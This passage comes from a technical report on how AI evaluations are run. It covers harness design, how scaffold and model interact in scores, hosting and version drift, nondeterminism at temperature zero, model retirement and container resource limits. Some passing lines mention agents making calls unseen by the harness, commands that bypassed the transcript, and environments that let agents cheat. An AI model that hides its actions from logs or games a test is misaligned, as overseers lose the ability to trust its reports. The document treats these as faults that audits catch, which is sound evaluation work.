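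*SURE-EVAL* (2026) proposes an evaluation framework that separately records everything that produced the answers (model version, software, hardware, numerical precision and inference settings) and everything that scored them (data, answer extraction, clean-up and metric). Under its rule, two results are directly comparable only if the relevant entries match or someone has declared them compatible.

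### How other harnesses divide the work

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness separates tasks from models at the level of single requests. A task is usually a short configuration file that names the data, the prompt template and the metric. The harness turns each question into requests, mainly to compute the probability of a given text after a prompt or to generate text until a stop sequence. Any model connector that can answer those requests can run the task. This design suits open models, whose token probabilities anyone can read, and makes it easy to add hundreds of question sets. But many commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities, so the harness can test their models only on tasks that ask for written text. A system of single requests is also a poor fit for an agent that works for an hour in a terminal.

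In Stanford's HELM, a part called a scenario supplies the questions, an adapter turns them into prompts, and metrics score the replies. Separating the questions from the prompting lets HELM's team prompt many models in the same way.

The parts of a harness also depend on the software they use. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official records question by question. One benchmark asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Its official and local runs each had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but no question appeared in both. The benchmark's code builds a table of product pairs and draws a random sample with a fixed seed, which should give the same sample every time. However, a newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, ordered the table's rows differently, so the same seed picked different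 pairs. Anyone who matched the two runs by identification number would have compared answers to different questions.

Harbor comes from the creators of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at the command line. Harbor's *Core Concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script, stored as files in a folder. The agent works in the container, and the test script then writes a numeric score to a file there. Its developers stress that the folder doesn't depend on the Harbor software, so other harnesses can run it too. Since May 2026, task authors have been able to run the test script in a sandbox separate from the agent's, according to Harbor's *News*.

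| Harness | What makes up a task | What the evaluator plugs in | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Data, prompt template, metric | A connector that answers single requests | Many question sets on open models |
| HELM | Scenario, adapter, metrics | A connector that answers prompts | Uniform comparison of many models |
| Inspect | Dataset, solver, scorer, sandbox | A model, a solver or both | Questions and agents in one system |
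| Harbor | Instruction, container, test script | A complete agent program | Coding and terminal agents |

Evaluators can use Inspect and Harbor together through Inspect Harbor, a package that runs Harbor tasks inside Inspect. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide how much human oversight an agent needs, uses the package to draw on both.

### A score belongs to the model and scaffold together

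Separate parts of the software do not necessarily contribute to the score independently, as results from CORE-Bench Hard show. This benchmark asks agents to reproduce the findings of scientific papers. Batzner and colleagues list scores and total costs for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in two scaffolds. The scaffolds are CORE-Agent, which was written for the benchmark, and Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent.

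| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% ($412) | 42.2% ($169) |
| Claude Code | 42.2% ($332) | 77.8% ($87) |

Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5 by 35.6 points and lowered Opus 4.1 by 8.9. If $s_{m,a}$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $a$, the interaction between the two is the difference between these changes:

$$(s_{4.5,\,\text{Code}} - s_{4.5,\,\text{CORE}}) - (s_{4.1,\,\text{Code}} - s_{4.1,\,\text{CORE}}) = 35.6 - (-8.9) = 44.5$$

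If the interaction were zero, the scaffold would add the same amount to either model, and evaluators could report one figure for the scaffold and another for the model. Here, switching to Claude Code raises the score by about 13 points on average, but that average doesn't describe the effect on either model.

The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, of which Opus 4.1 solved 23 with CORE-Agent and 19 with Claude Code. A difference of four tasks could easily be luck, so the table is weak evidence that Claude Code made Opus 4.1 worse. It is much stronger evidence that switching to Claude Code affected the two models differently. If we treat the tasks as independent, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, less than a third of the difference itself. Someone who had tested both models only in CORE-Agent would have had no reason to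 pay for an upgrade to Opus 4.5.

A developer's own scaffold does not always get the best results from its models. On CocoaBench, which tests agents on everyday digital work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.5% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 34.0% in OpenClaw, an agent from outside Anthropic.

CocoaBench also shows that scaffolds with the same accuracy can differ in cost and speed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% both in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in OpenClaw. The whole test cost $111 with Codex and $166 with OpenClaw, and the average task took 378 and 502 seconds respectively. A third scaffold, Cocoa Agent, cost $342 and scored only 36.6%. The choice between Codex and OpenClaw therefore matters to a company with thousands of such tasks to run. Equal scores also don't mean that the two agents solved the same tasks.

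The scaffold can also interact with the sandbox. *TerminalWorld* (2026) ran several agents through Harbor on tasks from real terminal sessions. Harbor's own agent, Terminus-2, needs only a working shell in the container. Harbor has to install the other agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, inside each container, and on some containers the installation failed. Mainly because of these failures, technical errors affected 4.5–21.5% of runs with the other agents, compared with 3.5–5.5% with Terminus-2. Counting these errors as failed tasks would give Terminus-2 an advantage unrelated to how well it works in a terminal.

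Public rankings seldom let readers separate such effects. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey of agent design, looked at the submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0. Every submission must make five attempts per task within the benchmark's time and memory limits, but prompts, versions and budgets may still differ. The survey therefore doesn't attribute differences in score to the scaffold alone.

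The evaluation therefore tests a model in a particular scaffold, and a report should name both with their versions. A claim about the model itself needs results from several scaffolds. A modular harness makes these runs easy to set up, but they can still be expensive. The four CORE-Bench runs above cost $1,000 in total.

### The layers around the harness

A harness can't do everything an evaluation team needs. In June 2026, AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the system the institute had built over two years. The playbook divides the work into five layers, and teams can adopt one without the others.

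| Layer | What it provides | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | A framework for tasks, agents and scoring, such as Inspect | Each team writes its own, and scores differ for reasons that nobody recorded |
| Isolate | Containment that matches the risk of the test | An agent's commands can reach the researcher's files, passwords or network |
| Connect | A managed route to model providers | Nobody has a complete record of calls and spending |
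| Run | Machines, data and computing for researchers | Results depend on one person's laptop and files |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for the largest open-weight models | The team must skip those models or rent them from a host whose set-up it doesn't control |

Connect is needed even though Inspect already has a model interface and a log, because many agents are finished products that call the model themselves. The harness can record what it asked the agent to do, but it may have no record of which settings the agent sent to the provider. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) had this problem when it used Claude Code to run a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, since Claude Code's command line doesn't expose all the settings of a model call. The researchers put a small program called a proxy between the agent and the model to set the temperature, the length limit and three other values on every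 request.

An organisation that routes all its calls through such a point gets a record of each request and reply from software that the agent doesn't control. An auditor can compare this record with the evaluation log. If the log contains 400 calls and the proxy recorded 460, the other 60 may be retries, calls to a judging model or calls that the agent made unseen. The proxy also lets the organisation keep its access keys out of the sandbox and stop a run that spends too much. However, the proxy can't record what happens inside the provider's systems, and it is one more thing that can break. AISI had to repair Inspect's own model proxy after some replies failed to get through with newer versions of OpenAI's software library.

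When the parts are separate, different organisations can also supply them. *PARMA* (2024) describes the design of a platform for assessing AI applications in which model providers, makers of test tools and auditors work together. The platform's requirements include automated and reproducible tests, support for different models and data sets, and the ability to add metrics for particular risks. In a system like this, an auditor could run a private test on a company's model without taking over the company's software.

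Two prominent testing organisations chose to replace their own frameworks with Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had run tens of thousands of samples on its in-house framework. After a successful three-month trial, *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, published in November 2024, announced that the organisation would build all new evaluations on Inspect. Apollo described the decision as not straightforward, but one argument in favour was that it would avoid duplicated effort. METR, which measures how well AI agents work on their own, had built *Vivaria*, a web application for running evaluations. METR now tells its users that it is moving to Inspect and winding down work on new features, and it recommends that new projects consider Inspect.

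METR still had to build the outer layers. METR's *Hawk* describes a platform that takes a file naming the tasks, agents and models, starts isolated machines in the cloud, manages the access keys and collects the results in a database. Epoch AI also added its own record-keeping when it adopted Inspect. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes an internal system that links every evaluation to the exact version of the code that ran it. At that time, the public could see only approximate copies of that code.

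### Keeping a shared collection working

Inspect Evals, the community collection that Qin and Tong searched for replayable claims, started in May 2024 as a set of examples. It grew to more than 120 evaluations in one software package. Its maintainers had to check that each evaluation faithfully reproduced the original and keep all of them running.

In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) report that contributors ran leading models on each new evaluation and investigated any score that differed from the published one by more than 5%. Scores differed by this much fairly often, because papers left out details such as the temperature. Maintainers also read the logs to make sure that a model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a model look weaker than it is.

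To save money, contributors often ran only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy. Such a sample can be too small for the 5% rule. Suppose a model's true score is 50%, the copy is perfect, and the contributor tests 100 random questions. More than a quarter of the time, the result will miss the true score by more than five points. A faulty copy can also pass by luck. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that small samples add noise and may miss rare cases that matter.

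Evaluations also change after release. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* asks contributors to raise a task's version number whenever a change could affect its results or the way people call it. Readers can then tell when two scores came from different versions, if the people publishing the scores include the number.

Libraries caused more trouble because all the evaluations in one package must work with the same version of each library. Fixing an exact version for one evaluation may break another, but if the maintainers leave the versions open, a library can change an evaluation without anyone noticing, as pandas did in HELM. Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) gives a small example from November. The package installs a text-analysis library only for Python 3.12 and older, so a science evaluation that needs it doesn't work on the two newer versions of Python.

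On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped taking code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to one fixed commit. Users download that commit and install its libraries separately, so one evaluation can't break another. The older evaluations remain in the package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that exact library versions make results stable but cause conflicts when evaluations share a package. It also says that contributors were put off by the thorough quality checks needed to make evaluations reliable.

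Evaluations are easier to add to the new register, but inclusion guarantees less. Inspect Evals automatically checks that the repository is public, that the commit exists and that the name isn't taken. Anthropic's Claude then reviews whether the task can run, matches its description and contains nothing dangerous, and a maintainer can override its objections. Neither step reruns the evaluation to check the published score. The maintainers plan to show users the results of more quality tests, but these mostly wouldn't block a submission.

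Fixing the commit also doesn't fix the versions of files the code downloads. *About the Register* requires contributors to fix those versions too, but the submission guide doesn't include this in its requirements or its list of checks. The omission matters most for agents, whose containers usually come from elsewhere. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined fully specified its harness, mainly because they identified containers by tags, which the containers' owners can later attach to different contents.

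### When many evaluators share one framework

AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires agent evaluations submitted to AISI to use Inspect. METR, Apollo and Epoch AI also use Inspect, so a fault in it could affect much of the published evidence about advanced models. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can spread its errors through the whole research community and may leave everyone testing the same abilities.

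Inspect has had such faults. AISI's list of fixes includes one for a function that left out some samples when reading a log, one for sandbox events that went missing when several tasks ran together, and one for agent commands that could bypass the transcript. If ten laboratories use the same faulty scorer, their agreement may make people more confident in the wrong number.

The LLaMA 65B case shows the value of having more than one evaluation harness. If everyone had used EleutherAI's, no other score would have contradicted the low one, and it would have seemed to reflect the model's ability.

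Private frameworks have bugs too, though, and fewer people look for them. A shared framework has many users who can report a fault, and one repair reaches everyone who updates. If the logs record the framework's version, teams can also find out which old results the fault affected. Shared frameworks also help research. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) examined only benchmarks with an Inspect version, so that differences in scaffolds and environments would not interfere with its search for flaws. This restriction excluded benchmarks that nobody had brought into Inspect.

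The shared framework is the better choice for most teams, and it leaves them time to check their most important results in a second one. The check works only if the second framework replaces the part that might be wrong. If a team runs a Harbor task in both Harbor and Inspect, different software manages the agent and keeps the log, but the same test script decides the score, so the check won't catch a mistake in the script.

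## Fixing which model is tested and how it is called

In a modular harness, an evaluator chooses the model with a single setting, such as `--model provider/model-a`. That setting doesn't fully specify the system being tested. The name may refer to a newer version next month, and whoever runs the model also chooses the software, the hardware and some of the settings.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produced) and run the model on their own machines. Evaluators can reach closed models such as Claude and GPT-6 only through an interface, or API, that the developer or a partner company operates. This difference determines how much of the set-up an outsider can fix.

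| What identifies the tested model | Open weights on the evaluator's machines | Closed model through a company's API |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Yes, by keeping the files | Yes, if the company offers a fixed version, until it retires the model |
| Provider | Yes | Only among the platforms that offer the model |
| Inference engine (the software that runs the model) and its version | Yes | No |
| Numerical precision (how many bits store each number) | Yes | No |
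| System prompt (standing instructions to the model) | Yes | Yes in a direct call, but not always in a finished product such as a coding agent |
| Generation settings | Yes | The length limit, but often not the temperature |
| Reasoning effort | Yes, if the model has levels | The level's name, but not how much thinking it buys |
| Tool access | Yes | Yes, though the company can change tools that it hosts, such as web search |

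Many evaluators rent open-weight models from a hosting company, which chooses the inference engine and numerical precision. Hosts can save money by storing the weights less precisely or by using a smaller model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues found that a third of the Llama services it checked deviated from the reference weights.

Outsiders can detect some substitutions from the text alone. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether returned answers are plausible for the claimed model. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. When another model wrote 10% of the answers, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. But the method needs the claimed model's token probabilities, which usually requires a copy of the weights. Reduced precision can be harder to detect, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*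 (2026) found that detection depends on the model and the test question.

### What a version name fixes

Some model names always refer to the same weights, while others point to the newest version, and the two kinds can look alike. In Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` pointed to the latest dated version of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation and releases any updated version under a new name. OpenAI gave earlier models dated names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists only one version, `gpt-6-astra`, which has no date in its name.

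A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. Anthropic says it can change the systems around a model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and that this occasionally causes minor differences. A stricter safety classifier could, for example, lower a model's score on biology questions by blocking more of them. Reports should therefore give the dates of the runs as well as the model's name.

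### Settings that evaluators can and can't choose

Evaluators have often set the temperature to zero to make results more repeatable, but they can no longer do this with some leading closed models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless the reasoning effort is "none", a level GPT-6 Astra doesn't offer. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature. Earlier API versions still accept a temperature setting for older models such as Claude Opus 4.6, so the same request can succeed or fail depending on the API version.

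Reasoning effort is now one of the main settings that evaluators control. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them, and defaults vary by model. A separate "pro" mode makes the model do more work at any effort level. An evaluator who omits these settings accepts defaults that may differ between the models being compared.

Another default that affects agents is whether a model sees its own reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 normally don't, while GPT-5.6 models do. If a harness doesn't set this option, a comparison between the two generations also reflects this difference.

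The length limit can lower scores without producing an obvious error. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning towards the limit, so a model can reach it before writing any visible answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, probably far more than a limit copied from an older multiple-choice test would allow.

### How much the choices matter

In December 2025, Epoch AI published *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter article that examined these choices by experiment. One of its examples is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Four popular code libraries ask the questions in different ways:

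| Library | Instructions to the model | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 for models behind an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step and end with "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the letter of the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Same as simple-evals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

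Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a single score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and scores varied by a similar amount when Epoch AI repeated the test with the same settings.

Older models may have been more sensitive to settings such as the prompt and temperature. Epoch AI reports on its benchmarking site that Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI suspected that different settings caused the gap but couldn't identify them, because developers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

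The choice of host had a much larger effect. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs and keeping everything else the same. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives the results for GLM-4.6 at 15 hosts. The model scored about 80% at Together and through Fireworks' own API, but below 40% at Mancer and AtlasCloud.

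These scores don't show that Mancer and AtlasCloud ran a worse model. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, which it doesn't normally do in its published benchmark results. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. Fireworks had such problems when Epoch AI reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The gap therefore partly reflects how reliable each service was. (OpenRouter paid for the experiments on its platform, and Epoch AI says it kept full editorial control.)

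OpenRouter didn't correctly pass the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss to Amazon's Bedrock service, and no error message appeared. The model performed the same at all three effort levels, so someone testing only through that route might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

Epoch AI ranks the choices in two groups, one for how evaluators set up the benchmark and one for how they reach the model.

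| Choice | Epoch AI's assessment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up: scaffold | Largest effect | Up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs |
| Set-up: environment | Moderate | Usually little effect unless it is broken or lets agents cheat |
| Set-up: prompt | Usually small for modern reasoning models on simple tests | 74–80% for gpt-oss, within the noise |
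| Access: provider | Largest effect | About 80% to below 40% for GLM-4.6 |
| Access: type of API | Not ranked | Up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI, and 23 points on a customer-service test, according to the developer MiniMax |
| Access: how the host splits the model across chips | Small | Measurable |

Whether the scaffold or the provider matters more depends on the test. A plain question set has hardly any scaffold, so the provider is the main concern if the test uses an open-weight model run by a hosting provider. For an agent built on a closed model with only one provider, the main concern is the scaffold. Epoch AI also found that providers served new models worse than established ones, which is a problem because demand for independent scores is highest just after a release.

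### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical answers

A model run at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though always picking the most probable token should make the answers identical. This happens even on an evaluator's own machine. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated the reason in 2025.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step of a calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, 1230 + 4 makes 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, 1230 + 8 makes 1238, which it rounds to 1240. In general, with rounding,

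$$(a+b)+c \neq a+(b+c)$$

To compute the probability of each token, a language model adds up many long lists of numbers. The chip can compute a whole sum on one core, or split it between several cores working in parallel and then add their partial results, which changes the order of addition. The faster method depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server is processing together. With few requests, splitting the sums keeps otherwise idle cores busy.

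The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so two identical prompts sent a minute apart can have their numbers added in different orders and get slightly different probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that, in ordinary use of a language model, the variation isn't caused by cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a chip always gives exactly the same result, and a server that receives exactly the same batch gives the same output.

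The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable. But if two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. The model then continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change too.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and the other eight with "New York City".

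To fix this, the laboratory rewrote the three operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch size. In one of them, the usual software might split 1,000 items into four pieces of 250 at one moment and into a different number of pieces at another. The new version always uses the same piece size, such as 256, which gives three pieces of 256 and a last piece of 232. With all three operations rewritten, all 1,000 answers were identical.

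The fix made inference slower. On a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds, while the first version of the fix took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The laboratory had not put much effort into optimising it. Two widely used inference engines, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach.

Requiring repeatable output for one request can also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but 415 when one of the 11 required repeatable output, because the server then had to process the whole batch the slower way. This gives commercial providers a reason not to offer the option. The paper proposes generating all text in the usual way, then checking only the requests that need repeatable output. The check recomputes the text in blocks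 of fixed size and goes back only where a token differs.

Even this fix doesn't let every laboratory reproduce another's exact text, because it works only if the model, the software and the type of chip all stay the same (*DiFR*, 2025). Setting a seed, the starting number for random choices, doesn't guarantee identical text either, because the probabilities the model samples from can still change. When *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) used fixed seeds with OpenAI's API, the answers still differed at a small number of token positions.

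Different text doesn't always mean a different score. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, and small differences have little chance to grow in a test that reads only one letter. Scores are more likely to change when a model reasons at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding differences in early tokens can change a model's later reasoning and affect its accuracy. Evaluators who can't control the server have to repeat runs to see how much their scores vary.

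### Changes behind an unchanged name

A product can change even when the model inside it does not. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the product had changed in three ways, although the weights and the API had not. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. LeadDev describes the other two changes. From 26 March, a bug made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt introduced on 16 April limited the model's text between tool calls to 25 words. Anthropic had fixed or reversed all three by 20 April.

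An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 3 March and again on 5 March could have recorded the same model name for two different set-ups. Setting the effort level explicitly would have protected the comparison from the first change, but not from the later two. Recording the Claude Code version and the test dates would at least have let others identify the affected results.

Evaluators can also rerun a small, fixed set of tasks at regular intervals to look for unannounced changes, though this won't catch everything. Anthropic says its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first.

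### After a model is retired

Closed models often become unavailable within a year or two. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in the model's name, and plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The CORE-Bench comparison of scaffolds used these two models, so nobody can now repeat it through Anthropic's API. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models on their platforms, which may give evaluators a little longer.

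OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its shutdown list shows only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks.

Once a model is gone, outsiders can still replay its results if someone saved the outputs, and they can give the same tasks to newer models. But they can't try a new prompt on the old model, collect more runs from it or test it on a corrected question, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath.

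A developer can sometimes restore access to a retired model. OpenAI says that some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and hopes to make those models publicly available again, but it acknowledges that researchers lose access in the meantime. Anyone who kept the files of an open-weight model can run it again if they have software that still works with it.

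The notice period is therefore evaluators' last good opportunity to save complete outputs and to run the old model alongside its replacement under the same settings. If they don't, they can't tell whether a later change in scores came from the new model or from a change in the test.

### What to record

At a minimum, evaluators should save the following for every run. The values describe an invented test of a closed model.

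```yaml
model: example-model-2          # exact name; for open weights, also a checksum of the files
provider: Example AI, direct    # or the service that passed the requests on
api: responses, version 2026-10
client_software: harness 1.4.2, provider library 3.1.0
dates: 2026-12-01 to 2026-12-03
inference_engine: unknown       # name and version
precision: unknown
hardware: unknown               # type and number of chips
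system_prompt: none             # otherwise the full text
reasoning_effort: high
reasoning_mode: standard
earlier_reasoning: kept between turns
temperature: not adjustable
other_sampling_settings: not adjustable
seed: not adjustable
max_output_tokens: 64000
tools: Python in own sandbox; no web search
failed_requests: retried 3 times, then scored zero (2 of 198)
```

An entry marked "unknown" is more useful than a missing one, because readers can see that the evaluators looked for the information and couldn't get it. If a setting has a default, evaluators should record the actual value, since the default may change.

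Evaluators should also save what the provider returned, because a requested setting may never reach the model. OpenAI's replies, for example, include the number of reasoning tokens used and whether the model could see its earlier reasoning. If a model uses about as many reasoning tokens at low effort as at high effort across a whole test, the evaluator should check that the setting reached the model before comparing the scores.

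## Controlling the environment in which agents are tested

An agent writes files, installs software, runs programs and responds to their output, so the test machine's memory, processors, time limit, network access and installed packages help determine which solutions can succeed. A model answering a multiple-choice question needs only the text of the question.

One task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires an agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that some models start by installing the standard Python data science libraries, while others write the mathematics themselves using Python's built-in functions, which takes far less memory. A machine with little memory runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Both approaches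 are reasonable, but the first can succeed only if the memory limit is high enough.

Time limits matter in the same way. In September 2025, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench removed an agent called OB-1 from their public ranking and asked its developers to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 soon returned to first place. The wrong limits hadn't changed which agent led, but nobody could know that until the developers resubmitted.

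### Six resource settings for one model

Most agent benchmarks run each task in a container, which packages software with the files and libraries it needs and separates it from the rest of the machine. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes a typical task today as a container that holds a whole project, sometimes with several apps running inside it. The software that manages containers reserves a specified amount of memory for each container and kills the container if it exceeds a separately specified limit.

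Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use could kill a container whose agent would otherwise have succeeded. The public ranking used a different sandbox provider, which let containers briefly exceed the recommendation. Anthropic discovered the difference because its scores didn't match the public ones. On its cluster, as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability.

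In February 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how resource limits affect benchmark scores. It ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources (1x) to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, or about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. If resources made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01).

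| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Rise in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1x to 3x | From 5.8% to 2.1% | About 2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| From 3x to no limit | From 2.1% to 0.5% | Almost 4 points |
| From 1x to no limit | From 5.8% to 0.5% | 6 points (p < 0.01) |

More memory can raise a score by saving runs that would have crashed, or by letting agents use approaches that weren't possible before. If it only saved crashed runs, each saved run could add at most one success, so

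$$\Delta S \le \Delta E$$

where $\Delta S$ is the rise in the success rate and $\Delta E$ is the fall in the error rate. From 1x to 3x, this holds easily, since errors fell by 3.7 points and successes rose by about 2. Anthropic found that most of the agents that crashed at 1x had not been on the way to a correct solution, so saving their runs added little to the score.

Removing the resource limit altogether, rather than setting it at 3x the recommendation, cut infrastructure errors by only 1.6 points but raised successes by almost 4. More than half of that rise must have come from runs that failed at 3x without an infrastructure error. Agents used the extra resources to install large libraries, start memory-intensive programs and run big test suites. Headroom of up to about 3x therefore mainly makes the test more stable, while anything beyond that also makes it easier. Headroom below 3x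 could still have a small real effect on success, since a p-value of 0.40 means only that Anthropic couldn't distinguish the first 2 points of improvement from noise.

Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction for its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also tried 227 problems from the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each. Increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by only 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need fewer resources.

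Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both figures for each task, with enough room between them for short spikes. In the format of Kubernetes, the container software that Anthropic used, an invented task with a 3x limit would look like this:

```yaml
resources:
  requests:          # reserved for the container
    cpu: "1"
    memory: 2Gi
  limits:
    cpu: "3"         # beyond this, programs slow down
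    memory: 6Gi      # beyond this, the system kills the container
```

The right multiple depends on the benchmark. Evaluators can find it by checking that scores at the lower and upper figures differ by no more than noise, and they should report the multiple they chose.

Anthropic advises readers of public rankings to be sceptical of any lead under 3 percentage points until the entrants have documented and matched their configurations. Moderate differences in resources moved the Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and statistical uncertainty adds another 1 to 2. The 3-point figure is a rule of thumb taken largely from one benchmark. It is probably too strict for tests that need little memory, and too lenient if one entrant had no resource limits, since removing the limits alone raised the score by 6 points.

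Some test conditions are harder to keep the same from one run to the next. Anthropic's staff noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when it is busy, but they didn't measure the effect. They suggest running public coding tests at several times and on several days. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

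A benchmark can also leave resources unlimited. Terminal-Bench Challenges, which Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced in June, sets no limits on time, memory or processors. This suits a contest to find the best result anyone can get, but a difference between two entries may come from the machines they ran on.

### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

Terminal-Bench's maintainers first repaired individual tasks, changing 28 of the 89 in version 2.1, released in May 2026. According to the release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026), eight of the problems came from resource budgets that were too small for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Other tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect.

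*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on versions 2.0 and 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. Twelve of the 19 agents moving two places each, for example, would produce that value. The ranking was therefore stable overall, though neighbouring agents could still swap places. Such repairs also affect cost estimates. On the changed tasks, 28.8% of the tokens counted as spent on failures under version 2.0 went on work that counts as correct under version 2.1.

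In July, the maintainers released version 3.0, a new set of 74 tasks, some of which use graphics processors or networks of several containers. Justin Bauer, a reviewer for the benchmark, explains in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that agents were failing some of these tasks because the budget was too small for the work. The problem affected the whole benchmark, and reviewers saw it only when they looked at what agents did across the full set.

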